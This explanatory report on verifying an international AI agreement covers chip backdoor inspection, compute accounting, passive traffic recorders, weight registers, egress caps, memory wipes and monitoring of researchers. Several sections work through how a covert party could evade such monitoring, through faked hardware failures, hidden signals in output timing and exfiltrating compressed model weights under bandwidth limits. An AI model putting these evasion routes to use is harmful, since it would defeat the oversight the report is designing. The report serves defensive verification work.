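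Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could search for backdoors at scale. A laboratory strips a chip layer by layer, scans each layer with an electron microscope, and checks that the result matches the layout the vendor disclosed. It then checks that this layout corresponds to the claimed circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so processing them one at a time could take too long. To save time, the laboratory could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, scan several samples at once, use microscopes with many beams, or examine only the part that holds the keys and security functions. Most of these shortcuts cost more or destroy more chips. Baker and colleagues still list matching a scanned layout to the claimed circuit as an open research problem.

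If the designer is also under suspicion, a device that perfectly matches its design could still contain a backdoor, as Crypto AG's machines did, so someone has to search the design itself. Baker and colleagues suggest mathematically proving that a narrow design behaves as specified and having outside experts test it with attacks. They would also revoke the vendor's authority to approve firmware, which could pass to the verifier. All this requires vendors to disclose valuable designs, although thieves have reportedly already stolen much of this information.

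Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026) found that microscope inspection can miss some alterations in all four chip generations they studied. They also found that designers can greatly reduce this risk by avoiding certain components. The newest of the four generations was the most vulnerable, and it is several generations older than current AI chips. Their improved detection method did find every alteration that an earlier team had planted in the same chips. Ilhan and colleagues reviewed the available protections for chip manufacturing and concluded that no single one is enough. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most damage.

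### Sensors on the power supply

A power meter is much simpler than a processor, so both sides are more likely to understand everything inside it. It can also measure a chip's electricity use without relying on the chip's firmware.

Baker and colleagues propose using such sensors for "compute accounting". The verifier estimates how much computing and electricity the declared jobs should need, then compares the estimate with the readings. If the prover is also running undeclared work, the declared jobs may seem slower than they should be, or the chips may use too much power. Temperature and electromagnetic readings may also not match the declared jobs.

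Compute accounting can expose large amounts of missing work, but its precision depends on how well the verifier can predict an honest operator's compute use, and making that prediction is still an open problem. If the prediction had a 3 percent margin of error, a data center with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000 of them, far above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster. The sensors also can't detect research that uses exactly as much computing as the permitted job it replaces.

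Even a simple sensor could contain hidden parts for spying, so Baker and colleagues would limit how much data each sensor can send. They suggest analyzing the data on a small cluster of computers that both sides secure. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, and the prover would control everything that leaves the room.

### Recorders without a jointly trusted chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes an approach in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. The parts that both sides rely on are passive, such as an optical splitter, which divides the light from one fiber between two or more. The simplest splitters are just glass fibers fused together. They have no circuits that could hide a function, and inspectors can take one to a laboratory at any time.

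The verifier's device hashes the traffic, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends. The prover also has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the device is sending nothing else. The device could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in properties of the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment receives the hashes and sends them out again with its own timing. Another splitter gives the verifier a copy of the retransmitted signal, so the verifier can check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes.

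Network traffic also contains random numbers, and whoever picks them could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same principle to audits. It adds a set of machines that a third party trusts to the sets that each side trusts separately, and no verdict leaves the sealed environment until all the machines agree. Replay needs fast AI chips, which the verifier may be unable to trust, so the verifier's own simple device gives the chips a job's inputs but not the output that the prover declared. Even a compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't know which output to produce.

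This is the most promising of the replies because it avoids the problem the warhead researchers could not solve, which was proving that a complex chip has not been compromised. Two rivals can instead compare the chip's output with that of their own machines. The comparison only helps if the machines don't share a flaw, so they need different suppliers, components and software. Researchers still have to build a complete recorder and test it against attacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design can't detect communication that bypasses the recorder, such as signals sent by radio or through the power line, so it still depends on physical monitoring of the building.

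### Telling a fault from an attack

A covert attacker, who must avoid being exposed even once, has to defeat every layer of monitoring at the same time. The compromised equipment has to keep producing plausible records, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes if a recorder were switched off. Those records also have to pass later audits, which may use better software.

An attacker's risk of exposure can add up over a long project. If an attack had a 2 percent chance of exposure each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of exposure within two years would be 88 percent. In practice the weeks may not be independent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* acknowledges that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the system, and an attack that works reliably on the copy may keep working on the real one. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing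 some details of the monitoring so that experts can test them, and keeping others confidential. An attacker could then build only an incomplete copy.

Even if an attack causes a visible mismatch, the prover can blame a fault. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. That number would vary by about ten from day to day by chance, so five faked failures a day would not stand out.

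Over a year, the fake failures would probably be noticeable. The cluster should have about 35,000 real failures, with a chance variation of about 190, and the fakes would add more than 1,800. But the verifier has to know the normal failure rate. If its estimate is off by 10 percent, or 3,500 failures a year, the fakes could still go unnoticed. This is a good reason to test the equipment for a long period before an agreement depends on it, as the system overview recommends. The verifier could also require the prover to hand over failed recorders, so that inspectors would have physical evidence to examine for each claimed failure.

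The verifier can also abuse faults by deliberately making its device give a wrong answer. The comparison then fails, and the failure can pass one bit of secret information to the verifier. The system overview therefore recommends agreeing in advance on how many faults are acceptable and investigating if there are more.

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate a specific problem, demand more intrusive checks, have the cluster temporarily paused, and finally impose partial penalties. The system overview also calls for a procedure that reliably attributes each anomaly to error or malice, but it does not specify how the investigation would work.

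## Declared models copied to unlogged hardware

A party can evade logging without falsifying any records by copying a declared model and running it on unlogged hardware. The declared data center continues to do permitted work and log it accurately, and the only violation there is transferring the model file off-site.

That file could stand in for most of a research staff. Scher expects that under most plausible agreements, automating restricted research would require unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a project too small to train a frontier model could still use a stolen copy. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the US research organization RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect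 more and more of the most advanced models' value to come from automating research inside the company, which gives rival states a strong reason to steal the models.

### Registering models and their copies

Researchers have proposed most parts of an accounting system for weights, though usually to prevent theft by outsiders. Such a system would start with a register of hashes. The developer would file a hash with the verifier for every checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at intervals during training. The register would also list each authorized copy, the building that holds it and the people who approved its transfer. Inspectors could then ask for the hash of the file on a particular machine and compare it with the register.

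The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues illustrates what custody would involve. Weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical drives, and two people must approve critical operations. The standard aims to make this level of security available by 2028 or 2029. Its most useful feature for an accounting system is that a full copy can leave quickly only as a physical object, which guards can count.

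Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium in a similar way, but they have a large advantage. They compare the material they find with the amount that should be there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 85, they have to explain the missing five. This kind of accounting can't detect the copying of model weights, because copying leaves the originals in place. If the register lists ten copies and someone makes an eleventh, inspectors still find all ten with the right hashes.

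A register can therefore confirm where the authorized copies are, but it can't show that no others exist. Even confirming the locations is difficult, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem because the prover may disguise the models.

A hash also won't identify an altered copy. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that proves their origin, could do this better. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) compared three defenses for weights and found watermarks the most promising because they were inexpensive and reasonably robust. However, a watermark could prove a breach only after inspectors had found a suspicious model by other means.

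### Approved-model lists

If declared chips may run only registered and approved models, a stolen or secretly trained model can be used only on unlogged hardware. The verifier can enforce this rule through replay. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, describes checking a model against an existing list as unambiguous. Deciding which models belong on the list takes judgement.

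Scher explains that this judgement is hard because nobody can reliably rule out that a model can do restricted research. A list of permitted models is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones. A developer could try to make a model eligible by removing research material from its training data, making it forget certain skills or training it to refuse. Evaluators could then test whether it could still do restricted research. None of these methods is robust yet. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5 percent of the training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research, but testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

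The closest precedent is digital rights management, software locks meant to stop people from copying films and games. Scher notes that it has a poor record. The locks run on machines owned by the people they restrict, and an AI agreement would face the same problem.

Engineers are building ways to test enforcement. Amodo Design, a hardware company, is preparing a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Such systems might eventually support the claim that a data center is running a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. Lucid Computing operates a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

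### Limits on outgoing data

Counting copies can't reveal an extra one, so the verifier has to monitor the data leaving the data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument for an egress limit: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network. The limit therefore works even against attacks that nobody has thought of. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits to protect its models.

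A paper on confidential computing by Anthropic puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Plan A's cap is one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, so the model could leave in

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

At one kilobit (125 bytes) per second, it would need

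10¹² ÷ 125 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years.

Compressing the model shortens both times. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model to slightly more than one bit per parameter with little lasting loss of ability, and their results suggest that larger models may shrink further. The table applies the small model's compression ratio to the one-terabyte model.

| Capacity available to the thief | Full model | Compressed model |
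|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | under 2 days |
| 1 percent of that | 3 years | 5 to 6 months |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 36 years |

A sealed audit facility that sends out only short verdicts could probably work at one kilobit per second, but a research center could not. At Plan A's rate, the cap alone would delay a theft by only 12 days, so it works only with a record of what uses the capacity, such as Plan A's public database. A theft that fast would take all the capacity and crowd out every other user, so a thief who wanted to stay hidden would have to use a small share and wait much longer.

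In Brown and colleagues' model, the risk of discovery accumulates daily, as it does for an attack on monitoring equipment. If the risk is 1 percent a day, a 12-day transfer has an 89 percent chance of success (0.99¹²). With 1 percent of the capacity, copying the full model would take about 1,160 days, and the chance of success would fall to about one in 100,000. Copying the compressed model would take about 166 days and have a 19 percent chance. The cap allows more time for discovery, but how much that helps depends on how well someone examines the record.

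Outgoing traffic is hard to examine because an operator can hide data in ordinary-looking model output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the worst case for a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, with the attacker controlling every output. Even if the verifier replayed the outputs, the small differences that replay tolerates could carry about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. The exact replay described earlier could reduce this leak toward zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* adds a simpler rule, that every message leaving an inference server must be a response to an incoming request.

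These checks matter most in inference data centers, where a cap as tight as Plan A's would shut down the service. The same cluster of 200,000 chips would produce about 400 million tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is 800 megabytes per second, or a terabyte about every 20 minutes. Plan A relies on verified output in these data centers.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way to tighten the caps on the most capable models. A strong model would only answer very short questions from a weaker one, which would write the full text for the customer. Text also generally compresses better than weights, so a cap on compressed traffic would restrict customers less than thieves.

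An egress limit on the network has two gaps. It doesn't cover portable drives, and a single drive can hold a terabyte, so guards also have to control what people carry out of the building. And the limit protects weights only because they are so large. A new training method discovered inside the data center might fit on a page, and no workable limit would stop it from getting out.

### RAND's secure data center

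RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a data center designed from the start to keep model weights inside. It divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components and the rules for communication between the parts. RAND considers the technology proven enough to build such a center today and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

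Securing the center this way would mean limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would suit an inference center that runs a few approved models for selected users, but it would be a poor fit for a research center, where experiments constantly change the software.

### Wiping and reloading memory

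Declared machines might also hold unregistered models. An operator could keep one in spare memory and run it when monitoring would not detect it. To prevent this, a verifier could periodically have all memory wiped, then let the operator reload only registered weights and approved software.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how to verify that a machine's memory has been wiped without trusting the machine. The verifier sends a short random number, which the machine uses to calculate enough data to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The machine can't recalculate the data that quickly, so it can answer only if it has stored the data. If a hidden model took up one-fifteenth of the space, 50 random checks would have a 97 percent chance of exposing it. The wipe has to cover every connected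 device at the same time, because the operator could otherwise move the model between devices.

Amodo Design's own write-up describes wiping a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and then measuring how fast a server with H200 chips could fill its memory. From this, the engineers calculated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Some accounts of Amodo's work report a larger test, in which wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

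The 24-hour figure is based on the time it takes to fill the disks. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive in about an hour and 35 minutes, as the drive soon slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about a day. Using newer drives, or writing to several at once, might be faster.

The 100-terabyte figure seems to be the total spare space that drives across a whole rack reserve for their own use. Amodo expects to get the unwiped memory below about one gigabyte, but hasn't yet shown this on a full system. One gigabyte is far too little for a frontier model, while 100 terabytes could hold a hundred copies of the one-terabyte model.

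The wipe must also be fast. A daily wipe that takes 43 minutes would use about 3 percent of a machine's working time, but one that takes 24 hours would use all of it. Moving the disks out of the racks would help, and Amodo lists this as a question for future work. The verifier would then have to guard the separate storage, and network switches also have memory.

A wipe also does little good if the operator can send the forbidden model back in afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sets no limit on hidden data in incoming traffic, so a verifier relying on wipes would also need to restrict or check that traffic.

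### Copies that the register never covered

A register can start only when the agreement does, and unknown copies may already exist by then. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold model weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 report that found neither AI companies nor existing data centers could prevent a state from stealing weights. A government that had already stolen a rival's model would have little reason to declare it.

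A copy from before the agreement would matter less over time under Plan A, because frontier models keep improving. Under a halt such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it would stay at the frontier for as long as the halt lasted.

Copies of open-weight models cannot be accounted for, because developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A covert project can use the best open model without stealing anything, so guarding closed models denies it only their advantage over that model. That advantage may be small, since Scher puts the open-source community perhaps several months behind the frontier. An agreement could still forbid the release of stronger models. The closest precedent Scher gives is from 2013, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, added "intrusion software" to their control list.

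A developer can also imitate a model by training another one on its outputs, which is called distillation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the things a company has to protect. Egress limits do little to prevent distillation. A limit of one megabyte per second would still let about 32 terabytes leave in a year. If all of it were text, that would be roughly 16 trillion tokens, more than twice the 7 trillion that Brown and colleagues give for the original training of Qwen2, a Chinese model family. Plan A would also publish whatever left its research centers, so an imitator wouldn't have to send suspicious numbers of requests.

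Imitation is still a weaker route than copying. Brown and colleagues note that imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original. The imitator has to train a model, which takes more unlogged chips than running a stolen one. But a successful imitation wouldn't match any registered hash or inherit a watermark hidden in the original's weights.

### When the owner is the thief

RAND and Thiergart et al. designed their systems for an operator who wants to prevent the weights from being copied out. Under an international agreement, the operator's own government may want a copy taken out. That government may own the building, employ the guards and have the power to order the company to cooperate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* compares this to an insider threat, since the task is to stop the prover from communicating secretly with its own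 hardware.

Several of the protections would work only if the verifier helped run them. A rule that two people must approve each transfer would not stop a government that both of them answer to, so one of them would have to represent the verifier. The same goes for the guards who count drives at the door. Custody would also have to begin before training, because the developer could otherwise copy a late checkpoint, which is nearly as valuable as the finished model, before registering anything.

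*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers radio and power lines the fastest hidden channels that bypass the monitored cables, and recommends jamming radio signals and filtering power lines. The arithmetic for egress limits also lets a verifier concerned about weights concentrate on fast channels. A hidden signal of 100 kilobits per second would need two and a half years to carry the full one-terabyte model, and about four months to carry the compressed one.

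If a copy gets out anyway, none of these checks can locate it. The verifier would have to find the chips that run it or hear about it from someone involved.

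## Research done by people and small offline machines

A few people can do some restricted research without a copied model or a large cluster. They can read papers, think of a new training method, write the code and try it on a small model, using only machines that no log covers. They need a large cluster only later, to check that the method still works on a big model and then to train the model they want.

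### How much computing new methods have needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured the computing behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. All of them concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100 GPUs. About half would also have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which was roughly 10²¹ FLOP.

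Barnett assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight of them would need

10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at half speed the work would take only three days. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, including the variants its inventors tested. Eight H100s could repeat that in under an hour and a half.

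A quarter of the innovations used almost no operations. Many of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so a short test is enough. Some still required a lot of hardware because they divide training among many machines, and one paper used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A small offline group could not develop such methods, but it would have little use for them.

The draft treaty lets people keep computing power equal to at most 16 H100s outside declared facilities. In a post on covert projects, MIRI, the institute behind the treaty, interprets Barnett's data as showing that about two-thirds of the innovations used less than that. On that reading, the treaty's chip controls alone would have stopped only about a third of them.

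Newer innovations have used much more computing. Among those that used a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. All eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's table used more than 10²¹ FLOP. The median was about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s six months. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s.

It's unclear how much of that computing was necessary. Most of the recent work came from companies with plenty of chips, and Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. But the figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published.

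### AI agents with a few chips

In several experiments in 2026, AI agents did research with small amounts of computing. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, running each experiment for five minutes on one H100. They accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, which took less than eight hours of chip time. A single agent found none in 100 experiments. The improvements were mostly small adjustments, such as a different way of setting the model's initial numbers, and one only recalibrated the starting point.

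Gains of this kind can survive somewhat longer training. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) took programs that agents had found using ten-minute runs and ran them for up to an hour. One took 30 minutes to reach a level of performance that took the standard program about 46 minutes. The paper calls the transfer "substantial but not indefinite", and an hour is still very far from a frontier training run.

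In *Athanor* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave agents a larger task. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, had to turn a raw 4-billion-parameter model into a general assistant, with no research advice from humans. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, they raised its average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's own trained version scored 66.5. The agents' version also scored slightly higher on a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about. Sixteen chips of the same kind could supply that much computing in about nine days. A similar project, *RSI-Master* (2026), limited each run to 12 hours on a single H100, or on eight H20s for a 35-billion-parameter model.

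*Athanor* shows that AI agents can do competent research on a few dozen chips, though they only matched the performance of an existing small model. They mostly combined known methods, and some of the public data they used for training came from stronger models. The agents also ran on Claude, which is hosted in large commercial data centers, so under an agreement their reasoning would be logged unless the project ran a copied or open model on its own chips.

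### Results that change with scale

Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 versions of the Transformer, including a standard one, at 1.2 billion parameters. Only two beat the standard version after correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested new optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The best gave only modest speedups over the usual one, and these shrank to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

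An offline group could do some of this checking itself. Each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller runs took eight AI chips about 16 hours, and each larger run took 16 chips about three days. All nine modified versions that finished training at the larger size kept the direction of their effect, although their ranking changed. A group with 16 chips could therefore rule out many bad ideas without using a logged cluster, but it would still not know how the remaining ideas behaved in models hundreds of times larger.

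A small trial can also make a valuable idea look unimportant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, and a better way to divide computing between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Together these changes account for 88 percent of the gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

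In experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget, the advantage would be about 350-fold, but that is a long extrapolation from such small models.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers may struggle to recognize such innovations without large experiments. Barnett's figures support this for Chinchilla but not for the Transformer, which brought by far the larger gain. The Chinchilla work took about 10²³ FLOP, or the equivalent of five months on eight H100s, while the Transformer took the equivalent of 83 minutes on the same chips. The Transformer's inventors could see an advantage at small scale, even if they could not see how large it would become.

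Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small trials often mislead because researchers don't tune them enough. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used the results to predict the performance of one with 268 million. The predictions were accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings for each size, but they found no reliable pattern with 16 or fewer. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so eight chips could try 256 combinations in at most 32 hours.

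This would help an offline group, within limits. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound as researchers extrapolate further, and that research on training data probably needs other techniques. Their largest model has less than a thousandth as many parameters as a frontier model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favored large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. Researchers confined to small machines would look for methods that work on them, so the historical record may understate what a determined offline group could find.

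### Reviewing large training runs for new methods

A covert project that runs its final training on a logged cluster exposes its method to the review of training code described earlier. Scher considers this review one of the most valuable checks on covert research.

Under the draft treaty, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would first give inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved techniques, and could ask for saved versions of the model during the run. According to MIRI, the list would by default cover all major known methods, so an unlisted method would be evidence of restricted research.

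*Athanor* exposes a weakness in this plan. The agents got their results by chaining supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging several models' weights, and repeated training on the model's own outputs. All four would be on any list of known methods. To catch a new combination, the rules would have to cover how developers combine techniques, and inspectors would then flag a lot of ordinary engineering.

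Improvements that come from better training data may also leave no new method in the code. Scher suggests reviewing the data as well, for example to enforce limits on AI-generated text. Inspectors would need proof that the model was trained on the data they saw, and techniques for proving this need more research. Defining which improvements to forbid would also be hard.

A developer may also hold unpublished methods from before the agreement, and inspectors who found one later could not easily tell it from new research. The list would therefore need a confidential register of such methods from the start.

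Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval under the draft. MIRI suggests the list could eventually apply to all use of monitored chips, which would close this gap but greatly increase the number of reviews.

If the large run is also hidden, the review can't help. A secret site with 1,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's absolute limit for new training, in about 12 days.

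Successful offline research would also let the project use a smaller hidden site. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continued, work that once needed 1,000 chips would need 37 after three years. Gundlach and colleagues found much slower gains for small models, at most about 1.5-fold a year, which would leave the project needing at least 285 chips. Both rates come from the work of an entire research field, so a small covert group would probably progress more slowly.

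### How many researchers matter

Early research is so hard to detect from chip use that a verifier would also want to monitor the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues give a range of estimates for the number of such people.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
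| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 starts with the about 2,700 contributors named in six companies' publications and adds an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. The figure in the hundreds has weaker support. Scher and colleagues call it a common belief and cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall number.

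MIRI's post gives a gut estimate that algorithmic progress would fall to about 33 percent of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work. An intelligence service could easily watch 500 people, but by that estimate a third of the progress would continue without them, so the verifier would have to watch many more.

The draft treaty would track where researchers work, so that inspectors could ask questions when an expert left for an unexplained job. Offering researchers other work would also help. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists to reduce the risk that they would sell their skills.

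### Auditors and monitored workplaces

Inspectors could also work full-time inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI imagines OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors on site to confirm it.

AI research would be harder to inspect than a nuclear reactor, because researchers can take their ideas home. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what serious audits of AI companies need access to, including training processes, records of who uses how much computing, and staff for interviews. They define four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Their proposal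 concerns companies' safety claims, but auditors under a treaty would face at least as much deception.

Resident auditors would still make some offline research harder. They could compare a company's payroll with its declared projects, ask what a team of experts had been doing for six months, and notice when staff kept meeting about work that appeared in no record. Scher points out that research is difficult and researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a real project tends to leave documents. Companies could be required to keep meeting notes and code changes and hand them over on request.

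Monitoring software on work devices could extend oversight to researchers' daily activity. Many companies and government agencies already use such software to stop leaks, but Scher notes that oversight by outside inspectors would be new. The software covers only the devices it is installed on. For the highest-risk researchers, Scher therefore suggests controlled workplaces like the secure rooms where officials read classified documents, with no personal devices and a record of who enters and leaves. A researcher could still think about a problem at work and test the answer at home.

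The cheapest measure is a signed statement, made periodically by five or more employees from different parts of a company, that it is doing no restricted research and plans none. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts and punishes false statements. Scher thinks such attestations would fail against a highly competent adversary. Employees who don't know about a secret project can sign honestly, and those working on it may be under orders to lie. The statements would be more useful in an ordinary company, where each signer risks prosecution and so has a reason to ask questions before signing.

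All these measures suit known companies that mostly want to obey the law. A government running a covert project could recruit outside those companies and give its researchers unmonitored machines.

### Privacy and academic freedom

Monitoring researchers can also seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could use these tools for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that the data could leak. Automated analysis would reduce the intrusion, but it wouldn't protect researchers from their own government if the government controlled the software.

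Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument depends on their view that superintelligence may come soon, so someone who doubts this would see mainly the treaty's surveillance.

The draft also forbids teaching or publishing banned research, and Scher proposes that inspectors review papers in high-risk areas before publication. This would be a large change, because much of computer science relies on public papers and shared code. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to reveal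 how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

To limit the harm, the draft does not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous genetic experiments. The biologists could name those experiments, but a ban on research that would "significantly increase model capabilities" is much vaguer, and academics might avoid a wide area of permitted work for fear of violating it.

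### When AI systems do the research

Watching human experts works only as long as AI research projects need them. In August 2026, IFP reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while the evaluator METR projected in a simple forecast that over 99 percent of its tasks would be automated by 2032. IFP also reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time.

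An automated project could employ a handful of people, none of them well known. The AI systems doing the research would have no office, travel or career history to investigate. Scher adds that AI systems are easy to copy and that smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

Automation also gives the verifier a new record to inspect. A person can think about a training method without leaving any trace, but AI researchers run on chips, and if those chips are in a declared data center, their reasoning can be logged. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. To avoid the log, a project has to run its AI researchers on unlogged chips, which leaves less time on those chips for experiments.

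How far a small project could get this way depends on whether more thinking can replace more computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this with two economic models and got opposite answers. In the first, researchers and computing were strong substitutes, so many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

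*Athanor* offers a hint that extra AI researchers may add less than you would expect from their number. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection of training data, and they tested few alternatives afterwards. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agents being copies of one model and so starting with the same assumptions.

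## Chips kept off the books

A project whose researchers are AI systems depends mainly on chips, which it has to keep out of the logs. A party can do this by leaving some of its existing chips off the register when the agreement starts, diverting new ones on their way to a declared data center, or manufacturing them in secret. The verifier's main defense is to compare the number of chips the factories have made with the number in declared buildings. The difference is how many it still has to find.

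### Existing chips left off the register

The verifier needs an independent count of chips to check a party's register. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

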